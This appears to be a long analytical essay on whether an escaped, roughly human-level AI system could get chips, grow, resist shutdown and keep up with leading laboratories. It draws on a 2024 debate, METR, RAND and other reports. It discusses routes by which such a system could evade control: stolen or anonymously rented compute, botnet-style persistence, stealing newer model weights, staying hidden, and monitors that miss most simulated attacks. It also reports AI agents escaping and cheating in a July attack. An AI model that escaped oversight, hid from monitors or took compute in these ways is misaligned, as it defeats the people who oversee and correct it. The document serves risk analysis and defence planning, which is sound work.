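These limits apply only if the escaped system is no better than the AI systems on the market. A model that escaped while well ahead of them could earn a great deal in the months it might take others to catch up.

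### Getting the chips

A system that stole computing time would avoid paying rent, but it would still need the right machines. Most computers on the internet can't run a leading model. A good gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so even if the system compressed its weights to 5 terabytes, it would need more than 200 such cards, and home internet connections are far too slow for them to work as one machine. It would mostly have to steal time in data centres, where the customer may notice that their bill has doubled. A smaller model would make it easier to use stolen time on ordinary machines, but the copies would be less capable.

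Older chips are a poor substitute for new ones. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia benchmarks in which each recent GB300 chip supports 57.5 agents at once, while the older H200 supports 1.4. Nvidia has an interest in making its new product look good, but even a much smaller gap would matter. The table assumes that the escaped system gets an average mix of the 2025–2027 chips. If it got second-hand hardware instead, it could run far fewer copies.

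Very few companies supply new chips. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. An escaped system could not secretly manufacture its own chips, and governments that wanted to control who buys them would have to deal with only a few companies.

Export controls do not stop every shipment, however. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. One large American data centre cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. At that price, $3 billion buys about 60,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the chips running at the end of 2025. That quantity falls between the first two rows of the table, and smugglers with established buyers can evidently move it. An escaped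 system would also need the money to buy the chips and somewhere to run them.

In the 2024 debate, the participant who argued most carefully that rogue AIs would be hard to eliminate listed several ways they could get hardware. They could pay people to buy chips in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or have someone set up a fake AI start-up. But this participant declined to claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of the world's chips, or enough to compete with a well-funded company, because the world could probably deny them most of the supply and their position would worsen as manufacturers handled newer chips more carefully. Another participant disagreed, and thought that a system good enough at hacking might steal more compute than law-abiding laboratories could buy.

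The concession is one person's judgement, but that person is on the side with more reason to resist it, and the arithmetic supports it. A 5% share would cost $13 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025, and no criminal enterprise could easily hide spending that much. A 0.01% share is much more plausible. Where the share would fall between the two depends mainly on how well the system can steal and whether anyone is looking for it.

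### Whether copies add up

A million copies would get much less than a million times as much done as one copy if some of the work can't be divided. If 5% of a project has to be done in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times faster than one copy could. A thousand copies would get almost all of that speedup, and another 999,000 would add almost nothing. Faster copies would help more here than extra ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which a leading company, at the end of 2027, uses 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. An escaped system could also run fewer copies at higher speed, as far as its chips allowed.

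Some evidence suggests that the returns from adding more agents diminish steeply in practice. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents let a system solve more problems sooner but do much less to help it solve harder ones. In one of Naam's examples, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This gap may reflect the limits of research more than those of agents, since experiments need their own chips and people to decide what is worth trying. In a July 2026 report for Epoch, the economist Phil Trammell reaches the related conclusion that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well anyone can divide up their work and combine the results. However, according to the introduction to Naam's article, many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's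 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. So more agents do sometimes help with very hard problems, at least where they can try many approaches and check which ones work.

Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If three independent advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only about 3% of the time. But three copies of one model that share a blind spot, or three million, are still wrong 10% of the time. In the July attack, for example, the agents mistakenly believed that a scorer would check them for cheating, and days of discussion on their message board did not correct this. An escaped system could reduce the problem by mixing in other models, or by giving its copies different information and instructions, but it would first have to know that it had a blind spot.

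How much the number of copies matters depends on the task. Searching thousands of programs for security flaws or defrauding thousands of people can be divided almost perfectly among copies, because each attempt is separate and one success is useful even if the rest fail. Negotiating with a government or running a factory is much harder to divide, and one copy's bad decision can undo the work of all the others.

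## Whether people could shut an escaped system down

People trying to shut an escaped system down could aim to stop the running copies or to destroy every copy of the weights. To stop the running copies, they would have to find the hardware, which is bulky for a leading model, at perhaps 160 data-centre chips for a single set-up. To destroy the weights, they would have to find every copy of a file of 5 to 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk and uses no electricity in storage, and they could never be certain they had found them all. People who disagree about whether shutdown is possible often have different goals in mind.

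### The claim that there is no way back

The participant who opened the 2024 online debate about rogue AI claimed that the world would be past a point of no return once a system fully capable of autonomous replication and adaptation was loose. Such a system could get money and compute, make copies of itself and adjust to obstacles without human help.

The argument that people could not shut an escaped system down starts with the cost of renting chips. If a chip costs a dollar an hour and the system reliably earns more than that per chip, it can pay for itself and then for another copy, so its numbers grow until something limits them. If one cloud company restarted all its machines, copies would still be running elsewhere, and anybody who had kept the system's file could launch it again. Governments could not switch off the internet for long, because food deliveries to cities depend on it.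 A clean-up that removed 99% of the system would fail, because it could spread again from any one place where it survived.

The same participant put the chance at 60% that such a system would begin an irreversible slide towards loss of human control if it could also hide and resist shutdown. The slide depends on selection, since the copies best at surviving are the ones that multiply. Early versions might be stupid enough for people to stop. When a critic objected to talk of an approaching point of no return, the participant agreed that it went a bit too far but still thought people might be unable to get rid of such a system.

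Another participant in the debate made the narrower claim that rogue AIs of roughly human level, in a world much like today's, might be hard to shut down completely even if the whole world tried. The AIs would need to get chips, keep them running and evade the police, and none of this seemed to require superhuman ability. But the participant said they were not claiming that these skills would be enough for a takeover, or even for significant damage. Either would probably take much greater abilities, far more resources, or AI that people had already placed somewhere sensitive, such as the military.

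The narrower claim is much easier to defend, and it also works in reverse. If tests show that a model lacks the skills to avoid shutdown, that is fairly strong evidence that it would not be dangerous on its own in the outside world. Such a result is not evidence about what the model could do from inside its developer's network, as the same participant conceded.

### Growing large enough to notice

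The critic thought that escaped systems of around human level were overrated as a threat. They would have to operate in hiding, constantly fending off people trying to find them, and doing more work would make them easier to detect. A system that spent millions of dollars on compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and the police have many ways to pursue those. Governments might struggle to stop it from committing crimes, but they could stop it from spending the proceeds on compute. A world capable of pausing AI development could certainly keep chips from a few rogue AIs. The critic compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far worse.

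Others doubted that payments were so easy to police. One said they had rented three servers the week before, with 24 H100 chips in total, without any identity check. That is about a seventh of the hardware in the set-up above. Several people in the debate wanted cloud companies to check their customers as banks do, but an escaped system could still rent chips in whichever country had the weakest rules.

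A larger escaped system would be easier to notice. Renting 0.01% of the world's AI compute costs $26 million a year, and many start-ups spend that much without anyone checking whether their founders are real people. Renting 1% would cost $2.6 billion a year, which would attract auditors, journalists and tax inspectors. Such scrutiny is therefore much better at limiting how large an escaped system can grow than at preventing one from existing.

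Stolen compute has a similar limit. Chips that can run a leading model earn a lot of money, so their owners tend to notice when they stop earning. If a system openly took over a data centre, the owner could turn the machines off, wipe them and start again. A 2026 follow-up to the debate forecast on these grounds that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's compute for running AI. Even 1% of the chips, though, could do the work of more than a million people. Ordinary companies are much easier to break into. A security professional who replied estimated that at least two in three could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. Most of their machines couldn't run a leading model, but they could run a small one.

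### Worms, botnets and insurgents

The Conficker worm, which began attacking Windows computers in November 2008, provides evidence for both sides. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw about a month earlier, but an estimated 9 to 15 million machines were infected in January 2009. Microsoft, security firms and internet registries formed a group that worked out where the worm would look for instructions each day and blocked those addresses. This largely cut the worm off from its owners but did not remove it from the infected machines, and about 500,000 still carried it in 2019.

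By then it had done almost nothing for ten years. Its owners used it in the spring of 2009 to install a spam program and fake antivirus software, but the huge attack that many people expected never came. The defenders removed roughly 95% of the infections and nearly all of the danger. The remaining infections survived mostly because nobody cared enough to update some old computers.

Criminals who actively maintain a botnet (a network of infected computers under one group's control) can do better than that. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, then one of the most damaging botnets, but it returned that November. GameOver Zeus infected between 500,000 and a million computers, which passed messages to each other so that the botnet would not depend on a central server. An international operation still broke it up in June 2014. A new version appeared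 within weeks but never came close to the original's size.

An escaped system would be easier to shut down than these in some ways and harder in others. A leading model needs expensive hardware that somebody is paying for, while Conficker could run on any neglected office computer. But human-level AI could write itself a new method of attack when the old one stopped working, which Conficker could not do. Small models may be able to do this and also run on ordinary computers. The AI research newsletter *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) quotes a report on an experimental worm that runs AI agents on the machines it infects. Its builders say that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop it from spreading. They tested it on their own network, using models far weaker than the best ones. Defenders could use the best models against such a worm, but that would help only where someone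 deployed them.

Human organisations have also survived long campaigns to destroy them. The Maxi Trial in Palermo ended in 1987 with 338 people convicted of Mafia crimes, and the Sicilian Mafia still exists, though it has never governed Italy. The FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, fought for 52 years and had nearly 20,000 fighters at its height. It never took the capital, and most of its members disarmed after a peace agreement in 2016. Both groups survived for decades without taking national power, which fits the narrower claim.

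The Taliban are an exception. They lost power in Afghanistan in 2001, survived two decades of war against much richer opponents until those opponents lost interest, and retook the country in 2021 when American forces left. They also had advantages that an escaped system would lack at first, such as a population to recruit from and a border to retreat across. Still, anyone who relies on keeping an escaped system small has to assume that people will keep suppressing it for as long as it lasts, even in years when it causes little trouble.

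### Stopping it while it is still inside

A system would be far easier to stop before its weights left the company. METR examined this stage at four AI companies in February and March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and judged that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies gave METR their models' unedited reasoning and could not veto the report. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what mattered, though nothing suggests that it softened the main finding.

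The July attack on Hugging Face suggests what has changed since. The activity continued after the agents that began it had stopped, so it was more robust than anyone at OpenAI seems to have expected. But it was not robust in METR's strong sense, because hundreds of agents stopped at once when their runs ended.

Developers have since worked on ways to stop their AI systems in an emergency. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI now has an AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI believes this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten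 runs and missed 20 of them every time.

This kind of brake works only while the developer is running the agent. Axios also describes a Salesforce product that cancels the passwords and keys an agent needs. That would help against a harness that had moved to an outside computer, but neither tool would stop a model running on somebody else's chips.

### Who would give the order

The optimistic case assumes that people would respond. One participant in the 2024 debate found it plausible that humanity would hunt down every autonomous AI, but put the probability at only about 60% and thought the arguments could justify no more than about 70%. This participant knew of no country that forbids an AI to operate by itself if it obeys other laws. Dozens of governments would have to cooperate, or one would have to attack computers in other countries, as the United States and Israel did to Iran's nuclear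 programme. Governments have been willing to do that over weapons of mass destruction, but they might not do it over what looks like a number of small companies doing ordinary business.

Public pressure might be weak for the same reason. As long as escaped AIs did little harm, sceptics could point to that growing record and ask for evidence of danger. The July attack is some evidence against this, since it caused limited damage and still led to new bills in Congress. But it had a clear victim and a famous company to blame, and an escaped system that quietly sold programming work would have neither.

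Even willing officials might not be able to act quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, examines whether the US government could stop an escaped AI by cutting off its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. Officials would have to find out where the AI was running, and if the companies involved did not cooperate, they would realistically have to go through the courts. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. The report considers a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify, which is close to the human-level system discussed here and easier to shut down than many.

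Congress has been considering a different power. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which he and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. The bill would require leading developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in some emergencies. Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) objects that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

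After a full escape, the more basic problem is that a developer cannot switch off machines it does not run. A second bill from Moran might indirectly help more, because it would require developers to report security breaches and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. An escaped system is probably easiest to find in its first days, when it has little money and few machines, but outsiders can't start looking until they know it has escaped.

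They would also have to recognize that an AI was behind the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because other countries' responses would depend on it. An attack by escaped AI may look much like one by a hostile government, and a government that guesses wrong could spend the first days responding to the wrong enemy.

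A switch built into the chips would avoid some of these problems. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid, renewable licence. An authority could then disable a chip without knowing which building it was in. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank thought they would need strengthening against determined tampering. The countries that have advanced chips would also need to agree to require the technology in all new ones. The millions of chips already in use would still run without a licence until they wore out.

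### The last resorts

If all this failed, a government might consider measures that affect the whole planet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its peak, the pulse could put 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimetre long. But each pulse exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square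 kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

All this might do little to the AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing centres may be built similarly. Damage to the power grid would probably be worse than damage to the chips, so people might lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight back while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, because the attack would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable, and it is hard to imagine a human-level system that would justify using it.

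Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, though it would still disrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power and water. One way is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Local copies of the records would keep many sites working at first, but after a day most lookups would probably fail. Computers can use the numerical addresses directly, so losing the system might hinder people more than it would hinder a capable AI. Another way is for the largest network operators to stop announcing routes for traffic, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. These operators would have to act together, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

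Governments could also cut physical connections. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest. These approaches would slow the AI's spread but wouldn't delete any copies, and people would have to search for them without a working internet.

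The remaining option is to fight AI with AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would use up computing resources to keep them from the rogue AI, and hunter-killer AI that would track it down and remove it. Both would have to break into other people's computers. A participant in the 2024 debate similarly suggested that a full defence might require releasing huge numbers of controlled agents to seize idle machines first, which organisations might refuse to do because it is a crime. Hunter-killer AI would also have to be capable enough to win and restricted enough to stay under human control, and Vermeer is unsure whether it can be both. Vermeer thought this option more likely to work than the other two, although nobody has built such a tool.

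Vermeer's conclusion that existing tools may not be effective may not apply to a human-level system, because the paper assumes a far more capable opponent that is spread across the world, built into important systems and able to survive without human maintainers. The paper also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that requires long negotiation with other countries. Governments would try those measures first against a human-level system with a few thousand chips. Such a system would still need electricity, replacement parts and paying customers, and cutting off even some of its supply of any of these would shrink it. Defenders could also run their own models on whole data centres, while the escaped system would have only the computing power it could rent or steal. How much this would help depends on whether the defenders' models remain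 at least as good as the escaped one.

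## Whether an escaped system could keep up with the leading laboratories

The critic in the 2024 debate expected the defenders' models to be better than the escaped one, by a growing margin. Leading laboratories finish a stronger model every few months, and the people hunting an escaped system can use any that have come out since it left. To keep up, the system has to use a small fraction of the laboratories' chips to improve as fast as they do, while also earning money for rent and hiding from the police. The critic thought a superintelligence could do all that but a roughly human-level system could not.

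This is probably the best argument for bounded harm, because it assumes only that the laboratories carry on as they are and that defenders use the results. It doesn't require anyone to find the escaped system or sign a treaty.

The critic makes the same point with a comparison to North Korea's weapons programme. North Korea would fall further behind the United States and China every year, and if those two ever agreed to stop racing, China could press it to stop as well. The comparison works less well for harm that depends on an absolute level of ability. North Korea is far behind the United States in most military technology, yet it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An escaped system that fell behind would lose contests with newer models, but it could still do everything it could do when it escaped. How dangerous that is depends on how defenders have used their lead.

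### A tenth of the pace

A simple model shows how much the shortage of chips matters. Suppose an escaped system has 1% of a leading laboratory's compute. If the laboratory has the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025, that is 17,000 H100 equivalents, at a rent of about $270 million a year. Suppose also that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute:

system's pace ÷ laboratory's pace = (system's compute ÷ laboratory's compute)^0.5 = 0.01^0.5 = 0.1

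Each year the laboratory makes 12 months of progress and the system makes 1.2, so the system falls 10.8 months further behind. If the laboratory stops work when the system is six months behind, the system needs 60 months to catch up.

The square root is roughly what other people's models of AI research imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats research labour and compute for experiments as equally important, which gives each an exponent of a half. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports a similar formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

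speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

But a compute exponent near a half applies only if labour stays the same, and an escaped system's labour comes from copies running on the same scarce chips. If it has 1% of the laboratory's compute for experiments and 1% of its labour, the exponents on compute and labour add up to 1, and the system progresses at 1% of the laboratory's pace. That estimate is too low, because a hundred times as many researchers do not get a hundred times as much done. The true exponent is probably between a half and one, so the square root overestimates the escaped system's pace. A much lower exponent would be right only if good ideas mattered far more than experiments.

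| Exponent | System's pace, as a share of the laboratory's | Months lost each year | Time to close a six-month gap if the laboratory stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 8.2 | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10.8 | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 3% | 11.6 | 16 years |
| 1 | 1% | 11.9 | 50 years |

While the laboratory keeps working, the exponent makes little difference, because the system falls another eight to twelve months behind each year whichever exponent is right. Once the laboratory stops, the time the system needs to catch up depends heavily on both the exponent and its share of compute. With 0.01% of the world's AI chips, the system would have about 0.1% of OpenAI's compute, and even if its progress scaled with the square root of compute, it would need 16 years to make up six months.

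The model leaves out the compute needed to train a successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a leading laboratory's training run can take three months or more. On 1% of the chips, a three-month run would take 25 years. Better algorithms reduce the compute required. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that matching GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than it had seven years earlier, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, matching the laboratory's original run would take 100 times less compute after about five years, and the system could then do it in three months. The system could also train its existing weights further, which takes much less compute than training a new model, although nobody knows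 how much improvement this could bring.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The laboratories are speeding up, partly because AI now does much of their work. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times faster, but made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also need compute for experiments, and because some progress comes simply from training on more chips and data.

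Larger figures soon followed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa calculated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped them with nothing else, eight times the code would make them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, research would then move 1.8 times as fast. Kwa prefers an estimate nearer 2.5 for researchers' productivity, because AI may write longer or less useful code than people did. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the method.

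The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the comparison behind this estimate, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

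The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Only the unreleased models rule that out. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the strongest evidence. AI may also be improving more slowly at messy tasks than at tasks a program can mark.

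If the doubling is real, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra reasons that algorithms would have to improve two to three times faster to double overall progress, and that this would take four to nine times as much labour (the square of the speedup) if labour and compute are equally important. Sustaining the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times.

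Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's figures to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They published quickly and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been so far off, which is a reason to treat the dates with caution. But tests of public models also suggest rapid change. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure.

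Faster progress at the laboratories would mostly make it harder for an escaped system to keep up. A laboratory that doubles its pace makes 24 months' worth of the old progress in a year. A system moving a tenth as fast makes 2.4 months' worth, so the gap widens by 21.6 months a year, compared with 10.8 at the old pace. The escaped system would also benefit from AI labour. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. A system with one per cent of those chips could run tens of thousands, more than any laboratory employs today, but it would have very few chips for their experiments.

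### If the laboratories stop

The argument from relative pace assumes that the laboratories keep developing AI, but people might want them to stop. One participant in the debate pointed out that this would happen in much the same circumstances in which AIs might have escaped, because both are more likely if developers cannot control their models' goals. Governments might then halt the laboratories while the escaped system kept improving. The participant guessed that having fairly powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt to slow AI development about 20% less likely to work. If that is a relative reduction, a pause with a 50% chance of success would instead have a 40% chance.

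The critic thought a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle escaped systems. To enforce a pause, governments would have to know where the chips are and what people use them for, which would also let them find an escaped system. The participant agreed that this reduces the risk but thought that cutting off escaped systems completely might be considerably harder than greatly slowing AI development. A laboratory has human employees, which makes it easier to track and shut down than an escaped system.

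The critic's argument seems stronger, because governments would not need to cut the system off completely. A system six months behind and working at a tenth of the laboratory's old pace would close only 2.4 months of the gap during a two-year pause. It would need five years to catch up, and governments could use that time to tighten their control of chips. A pause that left idle chips unguarded would be more worrying. If the system's compute rose to 10% of what a laboratory had used, it would work at about a third of the laboratory's old pace and catch up in 19 months.

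A slowdown would help the escaped system much less than a halt. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its improvement of models. If the laboratories halved their pace, an escaped system improving at a tenth of their original pace would still fall another 4.8 months behind each year. It would gain on them only if they slowed by more than 90%.

### Downloading and stealing newer models

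An escaped system could use other people's research, much of which is free, instead of doing its own. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. A system that downloaded each new open model would stay about that far behind the public frontier, whatever its share of compute. The participant who opened the debate expected most of an escaped system's progress to come this way. Open-source programmers would keep finding ways to shrink models and run them across many ordinary machines, and the system would only have to copy their methods.

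Open models would not let an escaped system catch up with the leading laboratories, which have stronger models that they have not released. Defenders can also download the same open models. The system would keep up with an ordinary company's defences but remain behind anyone with a laboratory's help.

Stealing the laboratories' own weights would remove even that gap. If the system managed this once a year, the gap would return to zero each time, never exceed 10.8 months and average 5.4 months. A system that could rely on theft would hardly need research of its own. Given these numbers, it is fair to ask, as another participant in the debate did, why an AI with good hacking abilities would bother to improve itself at all.

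Lifland and colleagues think that if a laboratory soon trains AI able to replace its best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. An escaped system would lack an intelligence service's spies and patience unless it hired people who had them. The recipe is probably easier to steal because it is code and documents, but it is of little use to a thief who cannot afford the training run. The weights are ready to use but much harder to steal unnoticed.

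Stealing a model would also create problems for the escaped system. The stolen model might cost more to run, as Greenblatt expected of Mythos compared with earlier models, and the system could then run fewer copies on the same chips. The model would also have aims and habits from its own training, so the escaped system would have to retrain it or trust it, and might reasonably do neither. A laboratory that discovered the theft would presumably make further thefts harder.

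Even so, theft weakens the argument for bounded harm more than the possibility of a pause does. An escaped system could steal the laboratories' advances even while they work at full speed, and faster progress would give it more to steal. Whether it keeps up may then depend more on the laboratories' security, which did not look strong in July 2026, than on its own research.

### When research feeds on itself

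An escaped system might also make up for its lack of compute by improving itself, since a better model does better research, which produces a better model, and each round might take less time than the last. One participant in the debate thought that a system able to support itself would look fairly frightening even if it were only moderately good at improving itself. The critic replied that with so little compute, the system would have to be exceptionally good at either supporting or improving itself.

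Such a loop speeds up or dies away depending on whether research labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists describe this balance with r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

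Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough already, with people still doing part of the work. In their basic model, progress accelerates by itself when

effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The first term is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so the outcome depends on the part in brackets. The researchers measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that the loop would support itself only if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive, and estimated the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents at about 9%. That was below the threshold when they wrote in September 2026, though they thought the loop was getting stronger.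 Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's later findings that the gain per point has recently been growing.

Chips may limit the self-improvement loop however clever the researchers become. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used four AI companies' spending on staff and compute from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. This is above 1 if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments and below 1 if it cannot. Their first estimate was 2.58. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is in effect zero. If the second estimate is right, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments, and self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips slows to a stop.

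The two results come from the same 27 data points, and the researchers do not claim to know which is right. They also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this is weak evidence about an escaped system, because leading developers keep adding chips and an escaped system would have to do its research on whatever it could rent or steal. Kwa puts the growth in compute at about threefold a year.

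Even a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement would not let the escaped system overtake a working laboratory. The value of r depends on how AI research works, which is much the same for everybody, so the laboratories would start to accelerate no later than the system did, and from a higher speed. If a laboratory takes a year and a half to speed up tenfold, a system that starts at a tenth of its pace needs 15 years, because each round of the loop takes ten times as long. Self-improvement therefore widens the lead of active laboratories. During a very long pause in their work, however, the system could have time to accelerate, which would be a reason to keep hunting for it.

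### Natural selection

An escaped system might also become more dangerous without anyone, including the system itself, intending it. The participant who opened the debate expected that the copies best at surviving would multiply, and that over many generations their goals would drift towards survival and perhaps takeover.

The idea draws on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which applies it mainly to AI systems that people deploy. Hendrycks argues that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. Companies and armies under competitive pressure would adopt the AIs that win, including ones that deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever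 the AI intends. One example is an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor that they are less able to understand.

The critic called the argument fairly weak, because evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. A small calculation supports this. If 1% of the copies carried a variation that made them multiply 10% faster each month than the others, they would need four years to become half the population. A competent engineer, or the escaped system itself, could make the same change to every copy in a day. The participant who had raised the argument accepted the point about speed, and put more weight on what open-source programmers would do.

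Copies of one file also start out identical, so selection has little variation to act on. They could diverge through retraining, or through the notes and instructions they pass on, as the July agents did on their message board. But while people are hunting the copies, selection mostly favors those that go unnoticed. The same participant mentioned a simulation of evolution in which playing dead was a way to survive. A copy that stays hidden for years is hard to remove, but it gains nothing from a bid for power that would expose it. Selection would lead to takeover only if each small step in that direction helped the copies multiply, and the opposite seems more likely while the system is weak.

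Hendrycks's argument is more persuasive for AIs that people choose to buy, since those spread quickly and nobody tries to track them down. It is therefore much more relevant to whether people hand over power to AIs than to whether an escaped system gets better at research.

### How long human-level is likely to last

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the leading laboratories will pass through the human-level stage in about a year. AI that can replace the best researchers would arrive during 2027, and there would be a roughly even chance of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything by the end of that year. But the stage could last several years if Cunningham and colleagues' loop stays below its threshold, or if research depends on experiments as much as Whitfill and Wu's second calculation suggests.

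Some abilities may also stay at a human level long after others have surpassed it. Greenblatt judged in April that AIs had made little progress on work that is conceptually tricky or very hard to check. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. METR believed in the autumn that AI was not yet making highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

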